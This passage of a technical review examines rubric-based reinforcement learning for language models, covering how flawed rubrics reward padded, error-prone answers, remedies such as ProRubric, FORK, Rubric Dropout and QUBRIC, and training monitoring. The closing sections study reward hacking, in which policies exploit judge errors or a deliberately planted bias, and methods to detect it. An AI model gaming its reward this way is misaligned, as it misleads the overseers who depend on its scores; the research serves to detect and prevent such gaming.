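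His evidence comes from conversations with university teachers, not from an experiment. He also exempts tasks where the criteria fully define success, such as designing a solution that must be correct, efficient and robust. He admits that overall judgements have well-known faults too. For instance, markers grow more lenient or severe as they tire, and a mediocre essay can get a lower mark if it follows several excellent ones.

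His account of what markers do when the two methods disagree is most relevant to training. Many markers trust their overall impression and quietly adjust the criterion scores until the total matches it. Nobody makes that adjustment when a judge model gives separate verdicts and a program adds them up. An answer like D keeps its score of 1.0, and GRPO makes answers like it more likely.

Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, give a small example of how a total score can hide differences between criteria. Three students of Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays with a 16-criterion, 100-point rubric. The 24 essays by language models averaged 71.8 points, and the six by school students averaged 53.4. Spelling and an appropriate formal tone accounted for 45% of that gap, and all three readers gave every model essay full marks for spelling. The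 school students' essays did best on original content and natural phrasing, but the readers agreed far less about those qualities than about the total.

These gaps were measured on only six student essays with three readers, who also helped write the rubric, so their sizes may not hold elsewhere. The pattern is still a warning for rubric writers, because the qualities graders can agree on are the easiest to turn into criteria, and a writer who keeps only reliable criteria may drop some of what makes an answer good.

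### How criteria come to reject good answers

GPT-4o's dosing criterion for the bicarbonate question includes the phrase "about 150 mEq", copied word for word from the reference answer. RaR's instructions encouraged this kind of copying by asking for criteria that state exactly what to look for, such as "Identifies non-contrast helical CT scan as the most sensitive modality for ureteric stones". That criterion works because its question has one right answer. GPT-4o wrote the dosing criterion in the same form, although several doses would be reasonable.

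Suppose the policy writes answer B and a copy that differs only in recommending 150 mEq instead of 100. The copy scores 0.68 and B scores 0.49. If these were the only responses in the group, the copy's advantage would be +1 and B's would be −1, so GRPO would discourage B as strongly as if it were dangerous.

The policy might then learn the number without learning how to choose a dose. For this patient, 150 mEq is 2.3 mEq per kilogram, near the bottom of the range on the drug's label. For a patient weighing 25 kg, it would be 6 mEq per kilogram, above the top of the range. Popham's original objection does apply here, since the criterion rewards the answer to one task and not the skill of dosing.

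Shen and colleagues split criteria that many of the sample responses meet, but splitting too far can produce criteria that track quirks of those samples. If seven of eight samples recommend a safe dose of bicarbonate, and two of those seven also say to dilute it in a sugar solution, the writer may make dilution a criterion because it separates the responses. A good answer that leaves the method to the hospital would then fail that criterion. The filter that removes criteria favouring a weaker model wouldn't catch this if the stronger model tends to mention dilution.

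On JudgeBench, Shen and colleagues split criteria into narrower ones, raising the average number per rubric from 7.4 to about 20. When all criteria had equal weight, continuing the splitting until the filters had rejected 20 new criteria instead of 15 lowered the judge's accuracy from 70.0% to 66.3%. With weights adjusted for correlation, accuracy hardly changed (73.3% and 73.1%). Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to noise from overlapping criteria, but chance could also explain it, since the drop amounts to only about 13 of the test's 350 pairs.

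None of these experiments measures how often criteria reject good answers. The false refusal rates that Mahmoud and colleagues report for their judges don't measure this, because the reference panel applies the same criteria as the training judge. If a criterion requires 150 mEq, the panel will correctly fail an answer that recommends 100 mEq. A direct measurement would take answers that experts had approved without seeing the rubric and count how many failed an essential criterion.

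In the *RubricRAG* experiment on HealthBench, physicians' own answers averaged only 0.366, even under physicians' rubrics. Over-specific criteria may explain some of the low score, but a physician's short answer may also leave out things a patient needs.

### When the rubric prefers a worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the effect of incomplete rubrics by comparing the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three models of the reference panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without them.

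The same models gave opposite verdicts under the rubric and in the overall judgement, so a weak judge can't be the whole explanation. The trained model won on the rubric but lost in the overall judgement on 304 (70%) of the 432 prompts where neither comparison was a tie.

When they judged without a rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
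|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The direction of change in each of completeness, correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality was the same for all three models. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

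Using a stronger judge during training reduced the loss of quality but did not prevent it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Even with the strong judge in science, the trained model's answers won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

### What the rubrics gave credit for

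To look for a cause, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts by what the judge must check. Presence-based criteria, which a response meets by including something, accounted for 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which a response meets by avoiding something, accounted for 8.6%, and the rest fit neither group.

| What the criterion checks | Type | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
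|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | Presence | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items, such as three symptoms | Presence | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | Presence | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | Presence | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | Presence | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A fault to avoid, such as inventing eligibility rules | Absence | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
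| Correctness of the answer as a whole | Absence | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The imbalance arises because a writer can list the facts that a good answer contains, but not every way an answer might be wrong, bloated or beside the point. The bicarbonate rubric is an extreme case, because all seven of its criteria give credit for including something, and even its pitfall is about leaving out a warning.

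Disclaimers improved most, by 35 points. The same sentence about consulting a doctor suits almost any medical question, so a policy can learn it once and reuse it. Specific statements, which differ from prompt to prompt, improved by only 12.5 points. Disclaimers make up 8.4% of the weight but account for about a fifth of the total gain. Specific statements still account for nearly half of the gain, so the policy also learned to include more of the medical content in the rubrics.

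Narrow criteria may have encouraged the long answers too. Suppose an answer could include any of 40 relevant facts and the rubric gives credit for only 10 of them. The policy can't predict which 10, and it gets one fact in ten wrong. If it states 10 facts, nine are right and on average 2.25 of those earn credit, for a score of about 0.23. If it states 30, on average 6.75 earn credit and the score rises to about 0.68, but the number of false statements rises from one to three. Without a penalty for errors or length, each additional fact raises the expected score.

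Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at eight points in training. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53, where 1 is perfect) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false showed almost no correlation with the number of these criteria met (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come from answers making more claims.

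### How firm the explanation is

The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Answer length and the number of presence-based criteria met both rose during training, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. Training a policy on rubrics with more absence-based criteria would test the explanation directly. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't do this, but they name that kind of experiment as a next step. They also trained each setup only once, so repeated runs might give larger or smaller declines.

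The training algorithm may have contributed to the length. Standard GRPO divides each response's training signal by its length, so it penalizes each word of a long, low-scoring answer less than each word of a short one. Shen and colleagues used a variant that removes this division because it biases training. But the algorithm can't be the only cause, because with the same algorithm, medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length when the weak judge supplied the reward and 2.8 times when the strong one did.

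The comparison without rubrics can favor shorter answers. Its instructions told the panel to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. The correctness scale also counts errors, giving a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. A policy that wrote nearly three times as much as another, with the same error rate, would therefore get a lower correctness score. This is reasonable for medical advice, but doctors or patients might weigh completeness against length differently, and no people took part in this comparison.

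On HealthBench prompts, the same trained policy lost only 0.24 points of overall quality, instead of 1.02, and its correctness fell by 0.42. On 33% of prompts, again excluding ties, the trained model scored higher on the physicians' rubrics but the untrained model was judged better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues connect these milder results with the physicians' more balanced rubrics, in which absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight.

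That balance can explain why the two kinds of judging agreed more often. But the policy never trained on the physicians' rubrics, and the panel didn't see them when it rated quality, so the balance can't explain why overall quality fell less. The prompts themselves must account for some of that difference. The policy's answers to them grew to only 1.7 times their original length, so they had less room for padding and mistakes.

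## Keeping criteria broad enough

The bicarbonate rubric needs a dosing criterion that accepts more than one safe dose to score answer B fairly. It also needs a way to penalise content that no criterion mentions, such as the padding in answer D. Most of the remedies researchers have proposed do only one of these things.

### Rewording the criterion

An author can replace the single answer in a criterion with the range or purpose that makes an answer acceptable. For this patient, the doses on the drug's label come to 65 to 325 mEq over the first four hours, so the dosing criterion could read "Recommends between 65 and 325 mEq of bicarbonate over the first four hours". B then scores 0.68 instead of 0.49, and A stays at 0.38.

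A criterion can also state the purpose, such as "Recommends a first dose that corrects only part of the deficit and won't make the blood too alkaline". This wording accepts a sensible dose outside the range, and it suits other patients too. But the judge has to know which doses are safe, and a weak judge may not. The author can make the purpose the requirement and include the range as an example.

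If the author also drops the redundant step-by-step criterion, B scores 3.6/4.6, or 0.78, and A scores 0.43. But answer C, which recommends 400 mEq, also scores 0.78, because it fails the dosing criterion while B fails the formula criterion, and each criterion is worth 1.0. Preventing C from scoring this high still requires a veto or another way of combining the verdicts.

Rewording takes expert time, because someone has to know the range of acceptable answers for each prompt. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to testing it. A model restated each criterion in RaR's science rubrics as a description of what a good answer achieves, and kept the weights. In two training runs, the restated criteria raised answers' scores on a 100-point measure of directness, relevance and fit to the user by 1.6 and 2.1 points, which could be due to chance. But the restated criteria still required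 the same content, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an author corrects a criterion that rejects good answers.

### Grouping criteria into broad dimensions

The main proposal in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is ProRubric, which turns a long list of criteria into two to five broad dimensions before training starts:

1. A model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, sorts the criteria into groups that follow the stages of the task. For a medical emergency, these might be ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests, and deciding where the patient should go.
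2. The model rewrites each group as a short paragraph about what a good answer achieves. The paragraph ends with a failure clause, a condition that cancels the credit for the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.
3. Each group gets the combined weight of its criteria.
4. A program checks that every criterion belongs to exactly one group, and repairs or discards rubrics that fail.

The judge then gives one yes-or-no verdict per group. ProRubric doesn't need labels for which criteria depend on which, unlike GEAR, the method in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*.

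Grouping criteria changes how much reward the policy gains from learning each behavior. Suppose a group worth 2.6 points requires a safe dose, the reason for partial correction and the warning, and the policy gives the reason 80% of the time but a safe dose only 20% of the time. Under a plain sum, learning to add the warning every time is worth 0.9 points. In the group, the warning counts only when the other two are present, so if they occur independently it is worth 2.6 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 0.42. For a policy that already gives the reason and the warning 80% of the time each, learning to give a safe dose is worth 2.6 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 1.66, compared with 1.0 under the sum.

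The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub, three times with each reward, and measured rubric coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Rubric coverage here means how much of a question's own rubric an answer satisfies. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which check, for example, that an answer doesn't bury an emergency referral in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both.

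| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Rubric coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria in groups, not rewritten | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |

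Training on the ordinary weighted-sum reward lowered the policy's appropriateness by 28.1 points, and ProRubric recovered 10.8 of them with no loss of coverage. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on the weighted sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' consensus criteria for that question. The ProRubric policy met both criteria with a reply of 5,277 characters.

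Most of the improvement came from grouping the criteria, since the original criteria in groups did nearly as well as the rewritten ones. A single overall rating, the method behind RaR's best results, matched ProRubric without any grouping. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the overall rating scored slightly higher than ProRubric for appropriateness (47.6 to 45.8). ProRubric had a clearer advantage in science, where it recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, compared with at most 3.2 for the overall rating.

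The ProRubric policy's responses were still less appropriate than the untrained model's. The rewards for the separate groups are still added together, so extra material can still raise the total. Two judges compared the two models without a rubric and disagreed about which was better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 80%. ProRubric also scored slightly lower than the weighted sum (61.1 against 62.9) on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions that rewards broad answers.

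Simple imitation is a strong alternative to ProRubric. The same base model, trained to imitate the best of six sample responses to each prompt, scored 66.3 for appropriateness and about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench. But its score on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, fell by 5.7 points, compared with 0.1 for ProRubric.

Grouping criteria doesn't make an over-specific one broader. In the paper's rubric for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned the 32 criteria into four groups, and the group on recognising an emergency is worth 59 of the 233 points. An answer that urges the user to get help at once loses all 59 if it doesn't also say not to eat or drink. Grouping lowered B's score to 0.19 for the same reason.

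Rewording the dosing criterion first solves this, because this example needs both remedies. With that criterion reworded, the step-by-step criterion removed, and the dose, reason and warning in one group, B scores 0.78, and A and C both score 0.43.

ProRubric also creates compound criteria on purpose, and the most common error in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues was crediting a compound criterion that the answer only partly met. A judge that makes this error with a group of criteria brings back the problem with the weighted sum. A developer could instead have the judge grade each criterion separately and let a program apply the all-or-nothing rule, but then the whole group would get no credit if the judge wrongly marked one criterion as unmet.

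### Adding one fixed criterion

Adding the same general criterion to every rubric can also catch an answer like D. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests one that requires a response to answer what the user asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The criterion's weight is the total weight of the original criteria divided by the number of ProRubric groups. With four groups, the bicarbonate rubric would gain a criterion worth about 1.3 points. D would fail it and its score would drop from 1.0 to 0.80, while B would pass and its score would rise to 0.59.

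Adding the criterion raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric, and coverage did not fall in either case. However, the new criterion rewards almost the same thing that the physicians' appropriateness criteria measure, so the test is biased towards it. For this reason, the paper doesn't count the criterion as part of ProRubric.

The judge also applied the criterion badly. It marked 54.0% of the untrained model's answers as failing. Inserting extra terms from the rubric into those answers raised the failure rate to 81.7%, about the same as inserting a mildly inappropriate recommendation (80.5%). Deleting the most important sentence instead raised it only to 57.1%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then reviewed a sample of the failures and found that 52.0% of those on the original answers were unwarranted, as were 67.3% of those on answers with only added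 detail. The criterion seems mainly to penalize added material, whether or not the material is harmful.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried two fixed criteria that helped much less. The first required every part of the response to be necessary, and the second required every claim to be correct. GPT-5.4 preferred the resulting policy to the untrained model on only 4.3% of medical prompts, compared with 3.1% without the extra criteria. The first criterion may be too strict to help, because if all 16 long responses in a group fail it, GRPO gets no signal from it.

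Fixed criteria seem to work better when each describes a specific fault. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a shopping assistant at Amazon. Rubrics for individual questions made the assistant more helpful than training on automatic checks alone did, but raised the rate of repeated recommendations from 2.8% to 13.2% and of invented product identifiers from 11.3% to 29.5%. Five fixed criteria aimed at such faults cut these rates to 1.6% and 7.7%, and average helpfulness fell by less than a point. A judge can check for repeated products much more easily than it can check whether an answer suits the user.

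### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

A weighted sum measures how much of the wanted content an answer includes, but not how much of the answer is worth including. Ryu and colleagues add that second measurement in a reward called FORK, published in October 2026. A model, the grader, does most of the work:

1. It splits the response into units of about one sentence and discards greetings and headings.
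2. For every criterion that the response meets, it finds the sentences that contribute to it. Each criterion has one credit, which those sentences share equally, so repeating a point earns nothing extra.
3. It chooses a threshold for the response, and sentences with at least that much credit count as necessary.
4. It separately decides whether each sentence is factually correct.

Precision, $P$, is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. If $R$ is the ordinary rubric score, the reward is

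$$r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the rubric score.

Suppose 10 of D's 40 sentences are both necessary and correct. Its rubric score is 1.0 and its precision is 0.25, so its reward is 0.40. Six of B's eight sentences support criteria that it meets. Its rubric score is 0.49 and its precision is 0.75, so its reward is 0.59. B now gets a higher reward than D, even with the faulty dosing criterion in place.

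But B's other two sentences, which recommend a dose of 100 mEq and repeat blood tests, count as unnecessary because the rubric rejects that dose and has no criterion for repeating the tests. If B left out the blood tests, its precision would rise to 0.86 and its reward to 0.62. FORK can therefore penalise good advice because the rubric's author forgot to include it.

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts from RubricHub. GPT-5.4 graded the results on held-out prompts:

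| Reward used in training | Rubric coverage | Precision | Wins against untrained model | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage, with more weight on absence-based criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Overall preference over the untrained model's answer | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
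| FORK, $\beta = 1$ | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Among the rewards that measured only coverage, the best one added new criteria during training and won 10.6% of comparisons. FORK scored 3.2 points lower on coverage than the standard reward, but with $\beta = 1.25$ it scored no lower (35.8). On a scale from 1 to 7, factual correctness was 4.90 before training, 3.77 after training on coverage alone and 4.81 after training with FORK.

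Putting more weight on the existing absence-based criteria hardly helped, probably because those criteria don't cover most faults. FORK checks every sentence, so it doesn't need a list of possible faults.

An overall preference reward is much simpler than FORK and won almost as often. The judge compares each response with the untrained model's, considering the rubric, necessity and correctness. FORK mainly adds coverage. In science, FORK won 61.5% of comparisons and the standard reward won 38.6%.

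The win rates may exaggerate the difference, because GPT-5.4 followed instructions that can favour shorter answers, taken from Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison. With different instructions, FORK won even more often (84.8%), but Ryu and colleagues didn't include the standard reward in that test.

FORK also requires several extra judgements for every response, some of them hard. On 40 sample responses, the training grader's verdicts on necessity correlated at only 0.53 with those of three stronger models, compared with 0.70 for correctness. The credit system partly makes up for this. Deleting sentences that it marked as unnecessary, up to 40% of the total, barely lowered the rubric score.

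### Varying the criteria during training

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave the criteria unchanged but ignore a random selection of them at each training step. A policy that has found an easy way to satisfy "well organised", such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, then gets no reward for it on some steps. The same criteria are ignored for every response to a prompt, since GRPO couldn't compare the responses otherwise. The judge still grades every criterion, so the method needs no extra calls.

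On one step, the bicarbonate rubric might keep only the criteria on patient data, base deficit, partial correction and the pitfall, so B would score 1.0 and A 0.38. On another, it might keep only those on the formula, the dose, the step-by-step calculation and the patient data, so A would score 0.50 and B 0.21.

These differences average out. Let $u$ be a response's lead over its group's average in weighted points, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If training drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, then

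$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\,u_{\text{full}} \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $u_{\text{full}}$ is the lead under the full rubric and $\delta_k$ is the response's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict. Dropout shrinks every lead by the same proportion on average, which makes no difference once GRPO rescales the rewards. What it adds is noise, and a lead that depends on one heavy criterion is noisier than an equal lead built from many small ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that this slows down shortcuts more than general improvement, but treat the idea as motivation and not as an established mechanism.

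The formula also shows that dropout can't fix an over-specific criterion, because the 150 mEq requirement still counts against B whenever it is selected.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, graded the policy on questions from other sources. The table gives its average scores late in training, from step 400 to step 600:

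| Policy | Test | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B | HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B | HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B | ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline in quality but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the 8B policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peaks were similar, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would gain little from dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly more harm than good on HealthBench-Hard.

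The gains on HealthBench-Hard could also be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran most settings once, but they trained the 4B medical policy twice with half the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2, which gives the 3-point gain in the table, and the other scored 23.1, no better than without dropout. The gains on ResearchQA are larger and appear at all three model sizes.

A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together. If the two arithmetic criteria in the bicarbonate rubric are each kept independently with 50% probability, both are missing on 25% of steps, and the arithmetic still earns points on the other 75%. If they are kept or removed as a block, both are missing on 50% of steps. Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in six comparisons, but the 2.8 comes from comparing it with the weaker of two repeated runs of ordinary dropout. Block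 Dropout's first run scored 1.1 points lower than the stronger one.

### Rewriting the question

A narrow criterion is fair if the question has a narrow answer, so QUBRIC (Zhang et al., June 2026) rewrites the question along with the rubric.

Four strong models answer the original question, and another model extracts the key points from their answers. The same model picks one or two of these points and writes a realistic scenario in which they are the only correct core answer. A check then discards questions that give the answer away or contradict themselves. The rubric writer compares a strong model's answer with the policy's and writes criteria for what the policy missed. A final filter keeps questions on which the policy meets 20% to 50% of the criteria, since the policy learns little under GRPO from very easy or very hard ones.

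In one example, a user asks how much testosterone is safe for men. A model told only to make the question narrower rewrote it to ask for the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline. All four sample responses failed all six criteria for that version, so the criteria could not separate them. QUBRIC's version describes an Olympic powerlifter with a testosterone level of 1,450 ng/dL and asks a sports doctor to review the case. Ten of its 13 criteria separated the responses, including one on ruling out natural causes.

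The bicarbonate question could include a hospital protocol of giving one fifth of the calculated deficit in the first four hours. The answer would then be 156 mEq, and "about 150 mEq" would be a fair criterion. But this would train the policy to apply a protocol rather than judge how much bicarbonate is safe, and real users will keep asking the question without a protocol.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on 8,000 rewritten questions and tested it on the hard prompts of ArenaHard, where a model compares answers to difficult requests:

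| Training | ArenaHard, hard prompts |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.0 |
| Rubrics for the original questions | 68.6 |
| Questions with clearer wording only | 67.1 |
| Scenarios written without key points | 73.6 |
| QUBRIC without the difficulty filter | 69.7 |
| QUBRIC | 76.5 |

Rewriting the questions and choosing ones of the right difficulty both matter, since removing the difficulty filter lowered the score by 6.8 points. The measured gain also depends on the grader. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded a later evaluation, QUBRIC's lead over the starting model on these prompts was 2.6 points instead of 5.5.

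The skills carried over to other subjects. The average score on three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning rose from 56.4 to 62.7, compared with 58.1 for rubrics on the original questions. The policy got slightly worse at following exact formatting instructions, and its IFEval score fell from 84.0 to 82.3.

### What each remedy fixes

| Remedy | Over-specific criteria | Incomplete rubric | Judge error | Size of policies trained |
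|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Fixes them | No effect | Helps if the criterion states the acceptable range | 4B, in a related test |
| ProRubric | Can make them more costly | Helps through failure clauses | May add errors on compound criteria | 4B and 8B |
| Fixed criterion | No effect | Penalises padding | Adds many errors if the criterion is vague | 4B, 7B and 32B |
| FORK | Can penalise the content they reject | Penalises irrelevant and false content | Needs more verdicts, some unreliable | 7B |
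| Rubric Dropout | No effect | No direct effect | Slows exploitation of the judge | 1.7B to 8B |
| QUBRIC | Makes them fair by narrowing the question | Little effect without fixed criteria | Helps, because criteria contain the answer | 32B |

All these policies are small by late-2026 standards, and language models did nearly all the grading, including all of it for FORK and Rubric Dropout. In a check against physicians' verdicts, ProRubric's grader agreed with the physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another. For QUBRIC, people reviewed 100 verdicts and found the judges right on 75% to 86% of them. Both methods also have some results that need no judge. ProRubric scored 65.1 on MedQA, compared with 62.6 for the weighted sum, and QUBRIC raised the score on MuSR, a reasoning test with fixed answers, from 64.5 to 68.8.

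Few experiments combine the remedies. Combining ProRubric with the fixed criterion worked better than using either alone. Adding a moderate penalty for drifting from the original model raised ProRubric's appropriateness from 36.8 to 48.0 and halved the length of its answers, but lowered its coverage from 35.0 to 30.5.

Rewording criteria should combine well with the other methods. It should come first, because grouping and FORK both make an over-specific criterion more harmful. FORK also works better with a complete rubric, since it treats content outside the rubric as unnecessary. Rubric Dropout suits long lists. It always keeps at least three criteria, so it would do little for ProRubric, which has at most five groups.

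## Monitoring training and revising the rubric

The remedies for narrow criteria limit the damage from a flawed rubric but don't rule it out, so a developer still has to watch for it during training. The usual way is to set aside a few hundred prompts and save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. Each checkpoint answers the same prompts, and the developer records five things:

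| What to record | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Whether the policy is still gaining points | Whether it deserves them |
| Reference-panel reward | Points that come from the judge's mistakes | Faults that no criterion covers |
| Comparison with an earlier checkpoint, by judges who don't see the rubric | Faults that no criterion covers | Which criterion to change |
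| Response length | Possible padding | Whether the extra text is useful |
| Pass rate per criterion | Where the gains and losses are | Faults that no criterion covers |

The first three work best together. If the training reward keeps rising after the panel's reward has levelled off, that suggests judge error, as with the weak judge that Mahmoud and colleagues used. If both rewards rise but judges who don't see the rubric prefer the earlier answers, as in their medical run with the strong judge, the rubric is probably incomplete.

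Length is the easiest of the five to record. A rapid rise is a good reason to read some responses, but a change in length can also have causes unrelated to the rubric. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an agent that searches the web and writes research reports. The agent's reward and response length both dropped at one point because the researchers had run out of credit with a search service.

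Pass rates show which criteria still provide a training signal. If every response meets a criterion, or none does, GRPO gets no signal from it. A rate near 100% may mean that the policy has mastered the requirement, or that the judge credits it too easily. A rate near zero may mean that the requirement is too hard, or that good answers don't meet the criterion as written. When each criterion applies to only one prompt, it helps to group criteria by type. Mahmoud and colleagues did this and found that their policy's gains came almost entirely from presence-based criteria.

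### Why the training reward can't say when to stop

GRPO changes the policy in whatever way raises the training reward, so the reward tends to keep rising whether the policy is writing better answers or exploiting more of the judge's mistakes. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training reward peaked at the last checkpoint or within 25 steps of it. But in the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward peaked at step 250, while training continued to step 475.

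*MetaRubric* reports that when Qwen3-8B was trained on HealthBench prompts, the training reward rose while the score from three stronger judges fell. This happened both with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and with GPT-5.4-mini. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward did not necessarily mean better results on their benchmarks.

The panel's reward is a better guide, but it is expensive. Having three models each grade 300 responses at each of 20 checkpoints takes 18,000 calls to some of the most expensive models available.

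### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no judge. A policy can usually write a much better answer by the rubric's standard if it sees the rubric first. As training teaches it what rubrics tend to require, it should come to write such answers without seeing one. The self-internalization gap measures how far it still has to go:

1. The current policy sees each prompt together with its rubric and writes ten responses.
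2. The same policy calculates how probable each response is when the rubric is in view.
3. It calculates the probability again with only the prompt in view.
4. The developer averages the difference over all the responses.

The calculation uses the average log-probability per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Let $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ be this average with the rubric in view and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ the average without it. For $N$ prompts and $K$ responses to each, the gap is

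$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i,j}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{i,j}) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{i,j})\right]$$

where $o_{i,j}$ is response $j$ to prompt $i$. The policy normally finds these responses likelier with the rubric in view, so $\Delta$ is negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.50 with the rubric and −0.70 without it. Then $\Delta$ is −0.20, and the policy finds each token about $e^{0.20}$, or 1.22, times as likely when it sees the rubric. If the second figure later rises to −0.60, the ratio falls to 1.11.

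In the four main runs, $\Delta$ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward. Two curves that both climb early in training will correlate strongly, so when they peak is better evidence. In every run, $\Delta$ peaked, meaning it came closest to zero, within 100 steps of the panel's reward. Both peaked at step 250 in the medical run with the weak judge, and at step 200 with a 14-billion-parameter policy. With a 32-billion-parameter policy, $\Delta$ peaked at step 325 and the panel's reward at step 400.

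In those three runs, choosing the checkpoint with the best gap would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for choosing the one with the highest training reward. These losses are small because the panel's reward mostly levelled off instead of collapsing. Stopping on time would also have saved up to half of the training.

The gap could also shrink because the answers written with the rubric in view got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked for this in both runs with the weak judge. The panel's scores for those answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Longer answers don't explain the result either, since answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

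However, the gap only measures progress on the rubric's criteria. With the strong judge, it kept closing until the end of training, even though the answers had become worse according to judges without access to the rubric. The gap therefore can't replace a comparison made without the rubric. A peak is also visible only after training has passed it, so the developer needs to keep earlier checkpoints.

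### Planting a bias and looking for it

It is hard to test a method for detecting reward hacking on an ordinary training run, because nobody knows exactly when the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by planting a known bias in the reward. One judge scores each response against the rubric. A second judge looks for a single irrelevant feature, and the response earns a bonus of 0.5 if it has that feature:

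$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b, \qquad b \in \{0,1\}$$

The policy learns from $r$, while the researchers can track $r_{\text{clean}}$ separately. The four features they tried were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself, and a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks.

They count hacking as having begun when two things are true at once. The total reward has pulled away from the clean reward, and the feature has become common among high-scoring responses. They applied 12 pairs of thresholds for these conditions and took the step that came up most often. By this definition, the policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs:

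| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio early in training | Hacking began at step | Detection agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
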